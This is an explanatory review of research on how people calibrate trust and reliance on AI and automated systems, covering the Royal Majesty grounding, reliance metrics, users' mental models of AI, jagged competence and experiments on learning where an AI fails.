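# How Mental Models, Explanations and Noticing Failures Shape Trust in AI Systems

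## What does it mean to trust an AI system appropriately?

Research on trust in AI systems studies how people decide whether to act on a system's output, and how well those decisions match what the system can do. Most researchers in the field aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. They want people to accept good output and reject bad output. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the question of appropriate trust to the 1980s, when it concerned early computer decision aids and the control systems of nuclear plants. People were already following plainly wrong advice at that time.

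A 1995 accident illustrates most of the field's concerns. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). On 9 June the cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came partly loose and the receiver lost the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating position from the last known point, speed and heading, with no correction for wind or current. The autopilot took its position from that receiver, and its makers had not programmed it to check whether the receiver had flagged the data as invalid. So the ship appeared on the screen to be following its planned route while wind and sea pushed it west-southwest. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles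 from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp and the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they never saw them. They plotted the ship's position on paper every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS unit, so the check could not reveal a GPS error. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's estimate, but once the GPS was on dead reckoning, both used the same speed and compass data and therefore agreed. The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and took it for that buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck 17 miles to the west. The second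 officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead, but he took no action.

The NTSB named the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as a probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's inaction. The officers were roughly right about how reliable the GPS was in general, as it had worked well for three and a half years, but they didn't realize it was unreliable that evening.

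### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) supplied the definitions that most later work uses. Trust is the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving the system in control.

Earlier writers defined trust variously as an expectation, an intention to make oneself vulnerable, or the risky situation a person ends up in. Lee and See sort out these definitions with a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions feed behaviour. In this sequence, trust is an attitude. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the machine on and a person's confidence in their own skill also help shape the intention to rely on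 it, and a shortage of time can then stop the person from acting on that intention. An operator may trust an automatic controller completely but never engage it because setting it up takes too long.

Relying on a system is different from trusting it, since an overworked operator may hand a task to a machine he doubts. Of the other factors that affect reliance, self-confidence has the best evidence in the review. Operators with little trust in an automatic controller and a lot of confidence in themselves tended to take manual control, while those with high trust and low self-confidence tended to leave the controller on. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

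*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes a philosophical objection to using the word "trust" for machines. We do not normally feel betrayed when an object fails us, as we do when a person fails us, so "reliance" looks like the proper word for objects. The paper answers that users often treat automated systems as if they had intentions, and so move from relying on them to trusting them. Lee and See add that a machine carries its designers' intentions, even if it has none of its own. That seems good enough for an empirical field, which needs a name for the attitude whether or not it makes philosophical sense.

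Recent studies of AI support the distinction between trust and reliance. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, said they had little trust in AI and complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, people who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation. That figure is itself questionable, because the paper also reports negative correlations between trust and agreement within the individual experimental groups.

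In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot, and then answered those five again. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a chatbot that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference. Participants followed the one that had always been wrong 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38% of the time. The paper calls this "trust", but in Lee and See's terms the percentages measure reliance and don't show what attitude lay behind it.

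### Matching trust to the system

Reliance can go wrong in two ways, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse, following a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, as when pilots let the autopilot crash their Airbus A320. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. For example, some paper-mill operators refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Studies of AI advice now mostly use the terms over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting correct output).

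Lee and See attribute misuse and disuse to a mismatch between trust and capability, which they describe along three dimensions. Calibration is how well a person's level of trust matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If a system is right 95% of the time on easy cases and 55% of the time on hard ones, but a user's confidence in it only drops from 80% to 75% between the two, that confidence is about right on average but nearly useless as a guide to any given case.

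Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A person with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot's grammar but doubt its citations. Experiments in simulated process plants suggest that people can make such distinctions. When one automatic controller developed a fault, operators lost trust in it but still trusted similar controllers that worked independently. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls with the system's performance. The trust of the Royal Majesty's officers lacked this, because it matched the GPS's record over the years but did not change when a cable came loose.

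The model also covers what trust rests on. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information:

- **Performance** is what the system does: its track record, reliability and predictability.
- **Process** is how it does it, meaning whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are now using it for that.

Lee and See match performance, process and purpose with the grounds on which people trust each other, which are ability, integrity and benevolence. An earlier theory held that trust in machines grows in stages, from observed performance up to something like faith. Experiments found that faith could come first, when operators had read a description of the machine's purpose but had not yet seen it run. Lee and See conclude that there is no fixed order. People use whatever information they have to guess at the rest, such as the process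 from the performance or the performance from the purpose.

Trust that rests on a single kind of information tends to be fragile. The officers had three and a half years of information about performance but apparently very little about process; the NTSB thought it likely that they did not know their position alarm could not detect this fault. Information about purpose would also have been useful. The manufacturer had designed the receiver in the 1980s as a stand-alone device, before the satellite network was complete. Falling back on dead reckoning was sensible for a navigator looking at the screen, but not for an autopilot that could not read the letters "DR".

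According to Lee and See, having information about a system is not enough for people to trust it appropriately, because they process that information in different ways. They may reason about it or rely on the system's category and reputation, and in either case feelings strongly influence their trust. Trust can therefore depend on cues unrelated to the system's capability. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as fast responses, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation.

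Trust and reliance also feed back on each other. A person who distrusts a system does not use it, and so sees little of what it can do. This matters most for machines that act, such as a pump controller, because nobody can observe the controller's behaviour while the pump is under manual control. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with very different ones. One engages the controller, watches it work and trusts it more, while the other stays on manual and never sees how the controller performs.

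### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This differs from getting the overall level of reliance right. For example, a person might face 100 choices with two options each, while an AI system recommends an option for every choice and is right 80 times. Rejecting a recommendation means choosing the other option, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer.

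| How the person uses the AI | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Accepts selectively | 70 | 5 | 75 | 85 |

The person in the middle row accepts 80% of the answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time. This looks well calibrated, but the person chooses which answers to accept at random, so they reject 16 right answers and only 4 wrong ones. They score 68 out of 100 (64 right answers kept plus 4 wrong ones overturned), while accepting every answer would have scored 80. The selective person accepts slightly fewer answers but scores 85, because they mostly reject wrong ones, keeping 70 right answers and overturning 15 wrong ones.

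In general, suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, and the person accepts right answers at rate *a* and wrong answers at rate *b*. The expected share of correct decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). Someone who accepts answers at random has *a* equal to *b*, and if the AI is right more than half the time, that person will make more correct decisions on average by accepting more answers. Selective acceptance beats blind acceptance only when the person overturns more wrong answers than right ones. In the example, the person overturns 15 wrong answers and 10 right ones.

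When an AI is very accurate, judging its answers selectively can be worse than accepting them all. If the selective person still accepts 87.5% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, but the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the person scores about 87, while accepting everything would score 95. The two approaches score the same when the AI is right about 86% of the time. Above that level, the person's judgement does net harm, even though it is far better than chance.

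A trust questionnaire cannot distinguish the person in the middle row from the person in the bottom row. It typically measures an overall opinion of the system, and both people could truthfully say that they trust it about 80%. That rating is relevant to calibration, but the 17 points between the two people depend on which answers each accepted, which a single rating doesn't capture. A change in ratings is just as hard to interpret. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their survey studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, reasoning that nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how good the system is.

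Counting how often people agree with the AI is better than asking them whether they trust it, but only partly solves the problem. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that two common measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, ignore whether the AI was right. Agreement also counts people who would have chosen the same option anyway and so did not rely on the AI. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments used, at least in part, a two-step procedure in which participants commit to an answer, then see the AI's and decide whether to change theirs.

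That procedure allows two finer measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains clearly. They use only the cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. If the person had initially disagreed with the AI on all 100 choices above, the selective strategy would score 87.5% on relative AI reliance and 75% on relative self-reliance. The random strategy would score 80% and 20%, and blind acceptance would score 100% and 0%.

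These numbers have limits. In the same review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants and 7 used a simulated AI. Outside the laboratory, people often ask a chatbot because they have no initial answer of their own.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with the usual definition. The definition judges each decision by its outcome, so someone who follows advice that was very likely to be right counts as over-relying if the advice turns out to be wrong. It also fails to separate two mistakes that need different remedies. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of following the AI when the AI and the person disagree, and they compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. They divide the shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following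 the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the 100 choices contained enough information to tell good answers from bad, the random accepter's whole shortfall would be discrimination loss, since 80 acceptances is the right number.

The distinction changes how one interprets experiments. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance in a study where people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the study and found that participants did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept, which suggests that telling such users to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

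### From explanation to appropriate trust

So the hard part is telling cases apart, and a popular idea about how people might learn to do it has three causal steps. Explanations improve people's mental models, the internal pictures they use to explain and predict what a system does. Better mental models help people notice when the system fails, and noticing failures makes their trust appropriate. Much of Lee and See's design advice fits this pattern. They want designers to show users a system's intermediate results in a form they can follow, and to show how its past performance varied with the situation. They also want training to cover the mechanisms that govern the system's behaviour.

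The chain draws on three bodies of research. Work on trust in automation, done largely with pilots, drivers and plant operators, provides the vocabulary above and a long record of people failing to monitor reliable machines. Research on human-AI teaming examines what team members need to understand about one another when one of them is a machine. The social science of explanation covers how people explain things to each other and what they want from the explanations they receive.

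Each link is a separate claim, and evidence for one gives little support to the next. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, an early kind of AI program. The information helped people judge the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

At the last link, noticing real failures can also make a person do worse. Suppose the random accepter in the example notices several of the AI's errors, has no idea what they have in common, and cuts acceptance from 80% to 60% across the board. The expected score drops from 68 to 56 (48 plus 8), because the errors made this person more cautious without helping them pick out the next wrong answer.

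## What do users believe about how an AI system works, and where do those beliefs come from?

Explanations lead to appropriate trust by shaping users' mental models, a concept from psychology. According to *Understanding Is a Process*, Philip Johnson-Laird described mental models as small-scale simulations of the world that let people reason about their surroundings. Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens applied the idea to the pictures people form of a situation or another agent as they interact with it. Computer interface researchers adopted the idea in the 1980s. In a 1983 chapter, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman observed that people's models of a system are incomplete, unstable, sometimes contradictory and sometimes superstitious. For instance, someone may start a new chatbot conversation after every wrong answer because doing so once seemed to help.

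Interface researchers usually distinguish a *functional* mental model, which covers how to use a system and what it does in response, from a *structural* one, which also covers how it works inside. Trust depends at least as much on knowing the system's *error boundary*, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong.

A person can know any one of these things without the others. For example, a man who dictates all his messages on his phone knows where the microphone button is and that saying "comma" produces a comma. He doesn't know how the phone turns sound into text, and he never rereads what he sends, so he doesn't know what errors it makes. A speech engineer who has never used that phone could explain the processing in detail, but couldn't find the button or say which words the phone gets wrong. The man's sister has never dictated anything, but she has received hundreds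 of his messages. She knows that the phone gets surnames wrong and drops the word "not" when he is walking near traffic, so she is the best judge of the three of which messages to check.

Wrong beliefs about the other two matters can also cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of someone who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should leave out of its records. If the belief is false, that person may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

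### Getting at what people believe

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they have to get people to express it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues sort the methods for doing this into four families. The first is interviews and open questions, which the researcher leads. The second is think-aloud and teach-back studies, in which participants lead by talking while they use the system or by explaining it as if to a learner. The third is structured judgments, which include comprehension scales and prediction tests, where people say what they expect the system to do next. In the fourth, participants draw the system or sort cards about it.

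These methods would rank the three people in the dictation example differently. The engineer would look best informed if they each drew the system's parts. The man would do well if they each had to teach a newcomer to dictate a message, and his sister would score highest on a prediction test.

Each method also has limits. Interviews capture only what people can put into words, and a question like "How do you think it decides?" may prompt someone to invent a theory on the spot. Drawings show parts and connections but are a poor way to express that something usually goes wrong. Comprehension scales record how well people feel they understand, which may differ from how well they do. Prediction tests avoid these problems but do not reveal why someone made a prediction, which may not come from a mental model at all. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*,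 point out that people might work with an AI system by trial and error, repeating whatever worked, without representing its abilities.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 empirical studies and finds that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on their theory of what a mental model is. This was especially true of work on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving and driver-assistance systems. Some studies evaluated people's understanding of one system, while others looked for lay theories about a whole class of systems. Many assumed kinds of model that are neither functional nor structural, such as analogies with familiar things or views of the AI as a kind of person. A finding that users have "poor mental models" can therefore mean several things, so it helps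 to check how the researchers measured them.

### Expectations before the first use

People have beliefs about an AI system before they try it. In the studies that Steyvers and Kumar review, people who were asked about hypothetical cases preferred human judgment when the consequences were serious, especially in life-and-death moral decisions, and preferred AI for tasks that seemed objective. Their answers depended heavily on the wording of the scenario.

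Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured such expectations in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The third of them who never learned any actual scores expected, on average, that another person would score 0.8 points out of 12 higher than they did, and that the AI would score 3.0 points higher.

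Such expectations partly come from what people hear about AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed 470 people either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One explained how language models predict the next word, another described useful applications, and the third presented the models as potential companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion video raised the average to 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. The difference is reliable, but even the companion group mostly doubted that the models had these capacities. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings.

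The effect on behaviour was smaller still. In a follow-up, 604 people answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. The videos did not detectably change how much people relied on Theta overall. But when its answers contained inconsistencies, people who had seen the next-word video relied on it less than the others did. A little structural knowledge may have helped them treat inconsistencies as a warning sign.

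### What people learn from use

Explanations and instructions can shape a mental model, but Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, hold that people typically build it from what they observe while using the system. The order of those observations matters. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to an early judgment, affected both people's mental models and their reliance on the system. According to Kelly and colleagues' summary, participants with a positive first impression of the system later predicted its performance more accurately. A bad first impression can leave people with a less accurate mental model, perhaps because they stop judging the system fairly.

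In 2012, Kulesza and colleagues studied the mental models people formed by using a music recommender, and how the soundness of those models affected their attempts to personalise it. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that understanding a system's inner workings can improve performance, learning and satisfaction. However, a music recommender is a favourable case because listeners know at once whether they dislike a song. They need a mental model to steer the recommender, but not to spot its mistakes.

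In *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021), Gero and colleagues used a cooperative word-guessing game and found that people tended to revise their models of the AI when something anomalous happened. They also distinguished players' beliefs about what the AI knows, how it behaves at a given moment, and how it behaves overall. A surprising guess could be evidence about any of these. A player who concludes that the AI does not know a word will adjust differently from one who concludes that it plays badly.

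Feedback on performance also corrects expectations, but not completely. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, the participants who learned the actual scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Nobody knows how far months of use would close such gaps, and Steyvers and Kumar note that little research has followed people's beliefs about AI over long periods.

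### A formal account of a user's beliefs

Kelly and colleagues describe these beliefs with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The theory explains a test score by two hidden quantities, the test-taker's ability *a* and the questions' difficulty *d*. The expected score rises with *a* − *d*. They apply the same formula to *perceived* scores. From a participant's repeated estimates of how well an AI system did, the researchers can infer how able the participant thinks the AI is and how difficult the participant thinks each set of questions is for it.

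This makes it possible to test whether people picture an AI as having one general ability or several. The researchers fitted one version of the formula with a single ability and another with a separate ability for each trivia topic, then tested both on estimates left out of the fitting. The version with separate abilities predicted these estimates better, so people did notice the AI's strengths and weaknesses. It gave the participants' actual estimates a typical probability of about 18%, against 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for random guessing.

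Participants in a study by Kelly and colleagues expected an AI that did well or badly on one topic to do similarly on others, much more than they expected this of another person. The real scores did not justify this difference, since the pattern across topics was nearly the same for the AI systems and the people. Participants who saw a weak AI do badly in the first round lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Their evidence comes from one trivia task and from online workers who had no particular knowledge of AI.

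The item response model cannot represent the effect of explanations, because only scores can change the user's estimate. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) instead model a person as assigning probabilities to several possible versions of the system. Suppose the man with the phone thinks there is a 70% chance that the dictation software can see his contact list. He expects it to get a surname right 90% of the time if it can and 20% of the time if it can't, so his overall expectation is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. If he then reads that the software has no access to his contacts, his expectation falls to 20% before he has seen any errors.

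### Generalising from a few answers

Nobody can test a language model on everything they might want to ask it, so users have to guess how it will do on other questions from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks.

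For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how the system answered one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. The changes they did make followed consistent patterns, and BERT, a small language model trained on the responses, predicted fairly well which pairs would lead to a change. It predicted one after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. People barely changed their estimate for a hard question when the system got an easy one right, but they lowered it sharply when the system got the easy one wrong.

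These inferences were often wrong. After seeing the model Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked the positions of players in a soccer puzzle, then failed on another with almost the same wording.

A more capable model can be less reliable on the questions people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first model discover its limits and give it only arithmetic. Users of the second see it handle advanced problems and trust it with all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model answers every question it is given correctly, while the second gets only two in three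 right. The second model solves more problems in total, so whether it is worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by scoring eight of them with the formula *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*). Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, *b* is the person's estimate of the probability that it will be correct, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so a larger α represents a more cautious user. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) for users with a threshold of 50%, but the worst (0.379) for users with a threshold of 99%, below even the much smaller Alpaca (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

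That conclusion rests on a gap of 0.013, and the values of *b* came from BERT's predictions of people's beliefs. Vafa and colleagues also divide each model's total by the highest total it could have reached. With a threshold of 99%, the result then depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions the model gets wrong, and getting fewer wrong barely improves GPT-4's score. The scores do show that this confidence was just over 60% for every model, large or small, so seeing one answer gave people very little idea of where any of them would fail.

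### Why uneven ability is so hard to predict

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI by what is difficult for humans. They tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, a weak model by current standards, got 82% of them right, while the average person got 67%, and it did no worse on the problems people found hard. Participants expected it to do worse on those problems, but difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected their predictions about another person. Participants also drew the strongest conclusions from failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones. These inferences make sense for people, since someone who cannot add will rarely solve equations.

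The item response formula shows how large the resulting errors can be. In one of their experiments, people solved 78% of an easy set of problems and 23% of a hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. Suppose a user sees only the AI's results on the easy set and assumes that the hard set is as much harder for the AI as it is for people. Under the S-shaped logistic curve that item response models commonly use, the user should expect the AI to solve about 14% of the hard set. A user who makes the same assumption after seeing only the hard set should expect it to solve about 96% of the easy one. The first user would reject the AI for hard problems, although it solves almost three times as many of them as people do. The second would give it easy problems that people solve more often.

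Dreyfuss and Raux had each participant choose 60 times between a human and the AI, 30 for each set, and showed them whether the chosen one succeeded. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, only 55% of participants settled on this policy, and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Some mistakes may have been bad luck, since a participant who divided the easy problems equally between the two would have seen people solve about 12 out of 15 and the AI about 10. But luck does not explain why the human-like presentation made mistakes more common, and the size of that effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people.

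People also judge an AI system's errors by whether a person might make them. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and an answer about baby food are both useless, but a person might plausibly make the first mistake. The study used pairs of answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. The less human-like errors reduced trust 75% more than the more human-like ones. Afterwards, 39% of parents who saw the less human-like errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human-like ones. Most of Dewey's answers were in fact very useful.

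AI researchers often call this unevenness "jagged intelligence", a term that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to Andrej Karpathy. It makes a question's difficulty a poor guide to whether an AI will answer correctly. Similarity to other questions is a poor guide too, because, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasises, a small change in wording or format can turn a correct answer into a confident error. Skilled professionals also have trouble predicting where AI will succeed. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

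*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the trouble to AI systems lacking abilities that people take for granted in one another. In its chess example, a language model repeatedly failed at an endgame problem without changing its approach, even though it was an excellent programmer and had already loaded a chess library that could have checked whether its positions were valid. A person with those skills would probably have thought of checking, so an observer who knows the model has them expects it to succeed.

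Knowing how an AI system is structured is only of limited help in explaining its uneven performance. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studied a neural network trained on a task with two known steps, the first of which computes five sums from a board of records. The network learned these sums unevenly, which explained part of its uneven performance on the whole task. But a network could contain the sums and fail to use them properly, and some errors remained even when it had the exact sums available. In a large AI system, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities to look for.

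## Does knowing when an AI system fails help people use it better?

People find it hard to guess where an AI system will fail, but they can learn this from experience or be told. To test whether this knowledge improves people's decisions, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, designed an experiment in which participants had almost no other way to improve theirs.

They define the error boundary as a function, *f*. It takes an input *x*, such as a patient's record, and the AI's output *h*(*x*), such as a prediction that the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. It returns "true" if the output is right for that input and "false" if it is wrong. The user's mental model is another function, *m*, which returns "true" for the inputs on which the user trusts the AI. Over-reliance occurs where *m* is true and *f* is false, and under-reliance where *m* is false and *f*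 is true.

The two functions may use different information. A doctor may know that a patient often skips her pills, which the record does not mention, while the AI may have test results the doctor has not seen. Bansal and colleagues therefore define *m* on the features the user can see.

### A game with only one thing to learn

In the experiment, online workers played inspectors on an assembly line. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes came past, and an AI system called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. The worker could accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always produced the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers saw the result after every choice.

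The true labels were random, so nobody could become good at inspecting objects. But Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as "wrong about every small circle", and people could score high only by working out that rule.

If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting a label earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. A worker who accepts every label from an AI that is right 80% of the time therefore earns nothing on average. A worker who knows the rule for when Marvin fails can accept the 80 right labels in every 100 and compute the other 20, which earns 3.2 cents per object. If Marvin's errors were impossible to predict, it would have to be right 96% of the time to be worth as much (20 × 0.96 − 16 = 3.2). In this game, knowing exactly where the AI fails is worth as much as removing four-fifths of its errors.

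Bansal and colleagues trace how one worker learned the rule about small circles. She lost money on a small red circle and stopped accepting those. She kept accepting small blue circles, but eventually began to reject them too after losing money on several. Then she accepted another small red one and lost money again. She apparently put the cases together after that, and from then on she rejected small circles of any colour and made the best choice every time. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

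Her early rule was too narrow. A worker could also adopt one that is too broad, such as rejecting everything small. With these payoffs, the narrow rule is the more expensive mistake, because she loses 16 cents on each small blue circle she accepts but forgoes only 4 cents on each small square she needlessly rejects. Someone who has just seen a failure and doesn't know how far it extends would do well to start with a broad rule and narrow it later.

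On average, workers' choices moved closer to the best possible ones over the rounds. Each version of the game had 25 workers, but the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't really trying. Since the score depends on learning the rule, this probably also excluded some people who tried and failed, so the results may make learning look easier than it was.

### What makes failures learnable

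Bansal and colleagues varied how complex Marvin's error rule was (*parsimony*), how noisy it was (*stochasticity*) and how many features workers could see.

Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on a single type of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. But scores rose when the researchers made the description of a single type longer by adding conditions, for example by changing "small circles" to "small blue circles". They attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. Keeping track of unrelated failures seems to be harder than remembering a detailed one.

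Scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew. A worker who sees more features has more possible rules to consider. If every feature has two values, three features allow 12 rules with two conditions each, and six features allow 60.

To study noise, the researchers changed how often Marvin was wrong about objects that fitted the rule and objects that did not. The payoffs determine what accepting a label was worth in each version:

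| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on other objects | Average result of accepting an object that fits | Average result of accepting another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three versions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% as the game went on, but in the last version it stayed near 50%.

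One likely reason is that accepting a label outside the error region earned only 1 cent on average in the last version (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), against 4 cents in the others. If a fifth of the objects fitted the rule, a worker who knew it perfectly would earn 0.8 cents per object instead of 3.2. The feedback was also confusing. In the first three versions, any loss meant that the object fitted the rule. In the last, with the same share of objects, about 41% of errors would fall outside the rule, so a worker would often lose money on a sensible choice. The noise made the rule both harder to learn and less worth learning, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

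Errors that follow a pattern can also look random to users. Marvin had access to features that workers could not see, such as an object's contents. If it failed on everything that contained a certain part, workers would see two boxes that looked identical and find that Marvin was right about one and wrong about the other.

Language models seem a bad case in all these respects, because questions have countless features and the failures are of many unrelated kinds and often depend on wording. But there is little evidence on how people cope with different kinds of failure. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors.

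Real users are also rarely told right away whether each choice was correct, so they must find other signs of failure. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, 2026) reports that people's mental models of a translation system improved with practice, mostly because they picked up on surface signs of error. They improved more if they knew some of the source language, and transcripts of the speech could also help. Surface signs don't help users catch a wrong translation that reads well.

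### When an update changes the errors

Developers may replace a system after people have learned where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who has worked for a year with an AI that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital, and who has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients. If she still trusts it on those patients, she may make worse decisions about some of them.

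The researchers tested this with the same game. Workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might go from failing on blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before. The first group scored higher than workers whose Marvin never changed. The second group scored lower than workers with the unchanged Marvin, even though their own was more accurate, because they had to learn a new rule.

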